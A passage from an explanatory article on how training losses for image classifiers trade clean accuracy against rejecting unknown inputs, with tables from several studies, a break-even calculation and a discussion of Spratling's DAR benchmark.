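LogitNorm is the least accurate of the three losses in every row, though it sometimes trails cross-entropy by only 0.2 points. In tests by Genç and colleagues, cross-entropy networks of the same design varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The gap on CIFAR-100 is clearer, at 0.9 points after the short run and 1.4 after the long one. Ding and colleagues attribute LogitNorm's lower accuracy to its features collapsing into a few directions, which leaves the network less information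 for telling classes apart.

After the long training schedule, ELogitNorm matches cross-entropy's clean accuracy on both CIFAR sets and beats it by half a point on ImageNet-200. However, its rejection results come from the short schedule, after which its accuracy was about 0.6 points below cross-entropy's on both CIFAR sets. A user who wants both the higher accuracy and the better rejection would need to check that the long schedule preserves the rejection.

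### When a loss gives up far more

The losses that Genç and colleagues compared differ much more in accuracy.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 77.10% | 86.66% |
| Prototype | 95.06% | 78.18% | 86.07% |
| Average precision | 94.93% | 77.21% | 86.71% |
| Triplet | 93.56% | 69.00% | 68.12% |

On ImageNet-200, the triplet network makes 2.4 times as many errors as the cross-entropy network and is also worse at rejecting unknown images. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 8 points lower, and it rejects far-OOD images about as well as cross-entropy does. It trades accuracy for better rejection only on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy is 1.4 points lower and its rejection is slightly better.

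The triplet network's low accuracy is a result of the loss and its nearest-neighbour labelling rule together.

### Are more accurate classifiers better at rejection?

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that are more accurate on their known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. This correlation suggests that training for high accuracy does not make a network too specialised to notice unknown classes.

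In most of the tests on standard datasets, a small network was trained on some of a dataset's classes, and the others were treated as unknown. With CIFAR-10, for example, the network was trained on six classes and tested on rejecting the other four. The tests used cross-entropy and two versions of a method that scores a picture by its distance from learned points that represent "not this class".

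The correlation of 0.95 between clean accuracy and rejection in these tests combines results from several datasets, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is when only the loss changes. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are fairly easy to reject, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. These differences can produce a high correlation even if, on any one dataset, losses that give higher accuracy don't give better rejection.

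Their ImageNet tests avoid this problem by keeping the known classes fixed and varying the network. The correlation across all designs was weaker in these tests, but within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both similar and dissimilar unknown classes. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the "unknown" classes.

Vaze and colleagues also improved a standard cross-entropy classifier with longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. These changes and a switch from the MSP to the MLS gave the best published results on four of six benchmarks. A more complex rejection method, improved in the same way, was hardly better than the improved classifier. Some of the training changes may help rejection directly instead of through accuracy, but the result shows that a user can often improve accuracy and rejection together.

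Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. With unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy gives a calibrated network, one whose confidence matches its chance of being right. They expect more accurate networks to be closer to this ideal, and so to have low confidence when likely to be wrong. But calibration is defined only for pictures of known classes, so a calibrated network can still be confident about unknown ones. LogitNorm networks also reject unknown pictures well, even though they are very poorly calibrated before rescaling.

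Later results show that small differences in accuracy don't reliably predict which loss rejects better. HEM and LogitNorm are usually less accurate than cross-entropy but better at rejecting a mix of mostly far-OOD images. In tests by Genç and colleagues, prototype loss was the most accurate on CIFAR-100, by about one percentage point, but cross-entropy was better at rejection. On CIFAR-10, prototype loss was again the most accurate but had the lowest near-OOD AUROC.

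The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A network that has learned its classes poorly, such as the triplet network on ImageNet-200, is likely to be poor at rejection too. Among networks that have learned their classes well, the loss can change confidence scores without changing many predicted labels.

### Corrupted pictures and unequal classes

A loss can lower clean accuracy somewhat without lowering accuracy on pictures taken in other conditions. Ding and colleagues' ImageNet-200 networks classified newly collected, corrupted and restyled pictures of the known classes with 43.92% accuracy when trained with cross-entropy, 44.20% with LogitNorm and 44.86% with ELogitNorm. Data augmentation can have a much larger effect. In Spratling's tests on CIFAR-10, PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals, raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 74.59% to 88.32%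 and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.36 points. Spratling and Schütt also tested HEM on corrupted pictures, but their abstract doesn't include this task among those where HEM beats cross-entropy.

The abstract lists learning from classes of unequal size. A network trained on such data tends to favour the common classes, and logit-adjusted loss counteracts this tendency. If one class has 100 times as many pictures as another, the rare class's logit must exceed the common class's by an extra 4.6 (the natural log of 100) to reach the same loss.

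### When is a lost point worth it?

As an illustration, suppose a new loss lowers clean accuracy by 1 point and cuts FPR95 by 33.87 points, LogitNorm's average cut on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments with the MSP. The old and new systems both reject 5% of known pictures, so those rejections don't affect the comparison. An error here means giving a picture a wrong label, and the calculation assumes that the new system accepts all the extra known pictures it mislabels.

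The table shows what happens to 10,000 pictures.

| Share of unknown pictures | Extra errors on known pictures | Errors avoided on unknown pictures | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 34 | 65 more |
| 3% | 97 | 102 | 5 fewer |
| 10% | 90 | 339 | 249 fewer |

If u is the share of unknown pictures, the two effects are equal when

(1 − u) × 1 = u × 33.87

which gives u = 1/34.87, or 2.9%. The new loss reduces total errors once unknown pictures make up more than about 3% of the input.

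This treats all errors as equally serious. If accepting an unknown picture costs r times as much as mislabelling a known one, the break-even share becomes

u = a / (a + rF)

where a is the loss of accuracy and F is the cut in FPR95, both in percentage points.

| Cost of accepting an unknown picture, compared with mislabelling a known one | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 22.8% |
| Half | 5.6% |
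| Equal | 2.9% |
| Twice | 1.5% |
| Ten times | 0.3% |

The more accurate network would probably be better for a photo-sorting program if unknown objects are rare and mislabeling them does little harm. In a medical system, better rejection might justify the lower accuracy even if only one picture in 300 showed a condition that was not in the training data.

The break-even share also depends on the two figures at the start. It would fall from 2.9% to about 0.2% if the accuracy loss were 0.06 points, as in the original LogitNorm experiments, or to 1.1% if the system rejected 62% of the extra wrong labels, as a standard CIFAR-10 network did with its ordinary errors.

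The break-even share would rise to 8.2% if the cross-entropy network used the energy score, because LogitNorm's advantage in FPR95 would shrink to 11.17 points. For a CIFAR-100 network whose unknown pictures were all scenes from Places365, LogitNorm lowered FPR95 by 0.89 points, so it would make up for a one-point drop in accuracy only if more than half of all pictures were unknown. A training loss that made rejection worse, as LogitNorm did for some near-OOD pictures, would not make up for lost accuracy at any share.

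Neither AUROC nor OpenOOD's version of FPR95 can take the place of F in this formula.

### One score for every kind of picture

Spratling's benchmark, published in *Neural Networks* in 2025, combines these considerations by averaging the detection accuracy rate (DAR) over five kinds of image (clean images, corrupted images, adversarial images, images of unknown objects and meaningless images). It uses the same threshold for all five.

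Rejection can also reduce the share of clean pictures handled correctly, which DAR measures and clean accuracy does not. On CIFAR-10, turning on rejection lowers this share by 1.3 points for a standard ResNet-18, because the system rejects more correct labels than wrong ones. This drop is larger than the effect of most of the loss changes above. On CIFAR-100, where the network makes more errors to reject, the share rises from 76.66% to 81.69%.

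Spratling used the benchmark to compare data augmentations and published robust networks, not losses. The table gives DAR for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown objects | Meaningless images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.20% | 80.92% | 3.57% | 74.61% | 62.62% | 62.98% |
| Adversarial training | 85.50% | 80.26% | 68.55% | 49.76% | 13.31% | 59.48% |
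| PixMix | 92.91% | 85.36% | 5.59% | 87.98% | 99.73% | 74.31% |

Adversarial training raises DAR on attacked images by 65 points but lowers average DAR. Even so, the best network Spratling tested was a large one trained on adversarial images, with an average DAR of 77.41%.

Each kind of picture counts for 20% of the average, but few real systems would receive them in equal shares. PixMix leads the standard network by 11 points on average, but the lead would be only about 1 point for a system whose inputs were 90% clean pictures and 10% unknown objects. If the only inputs were clean and attacked pictures, adversarial training would beat standard training once attacked pictures made up more than about 11% of the total.

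The comparison also depends on the threshold. When Spratling required the system to accept 99% of correctly labelled clean pictures instead of 95%, the averages for standard and adversarial training were practically equal, at 48.06% and 48.10%. An operator can adapt the benchmark by replacing its equal weights with ones that match the expected mix of pictures, and by giving more serious errors more weight, as in the break-even calculation.
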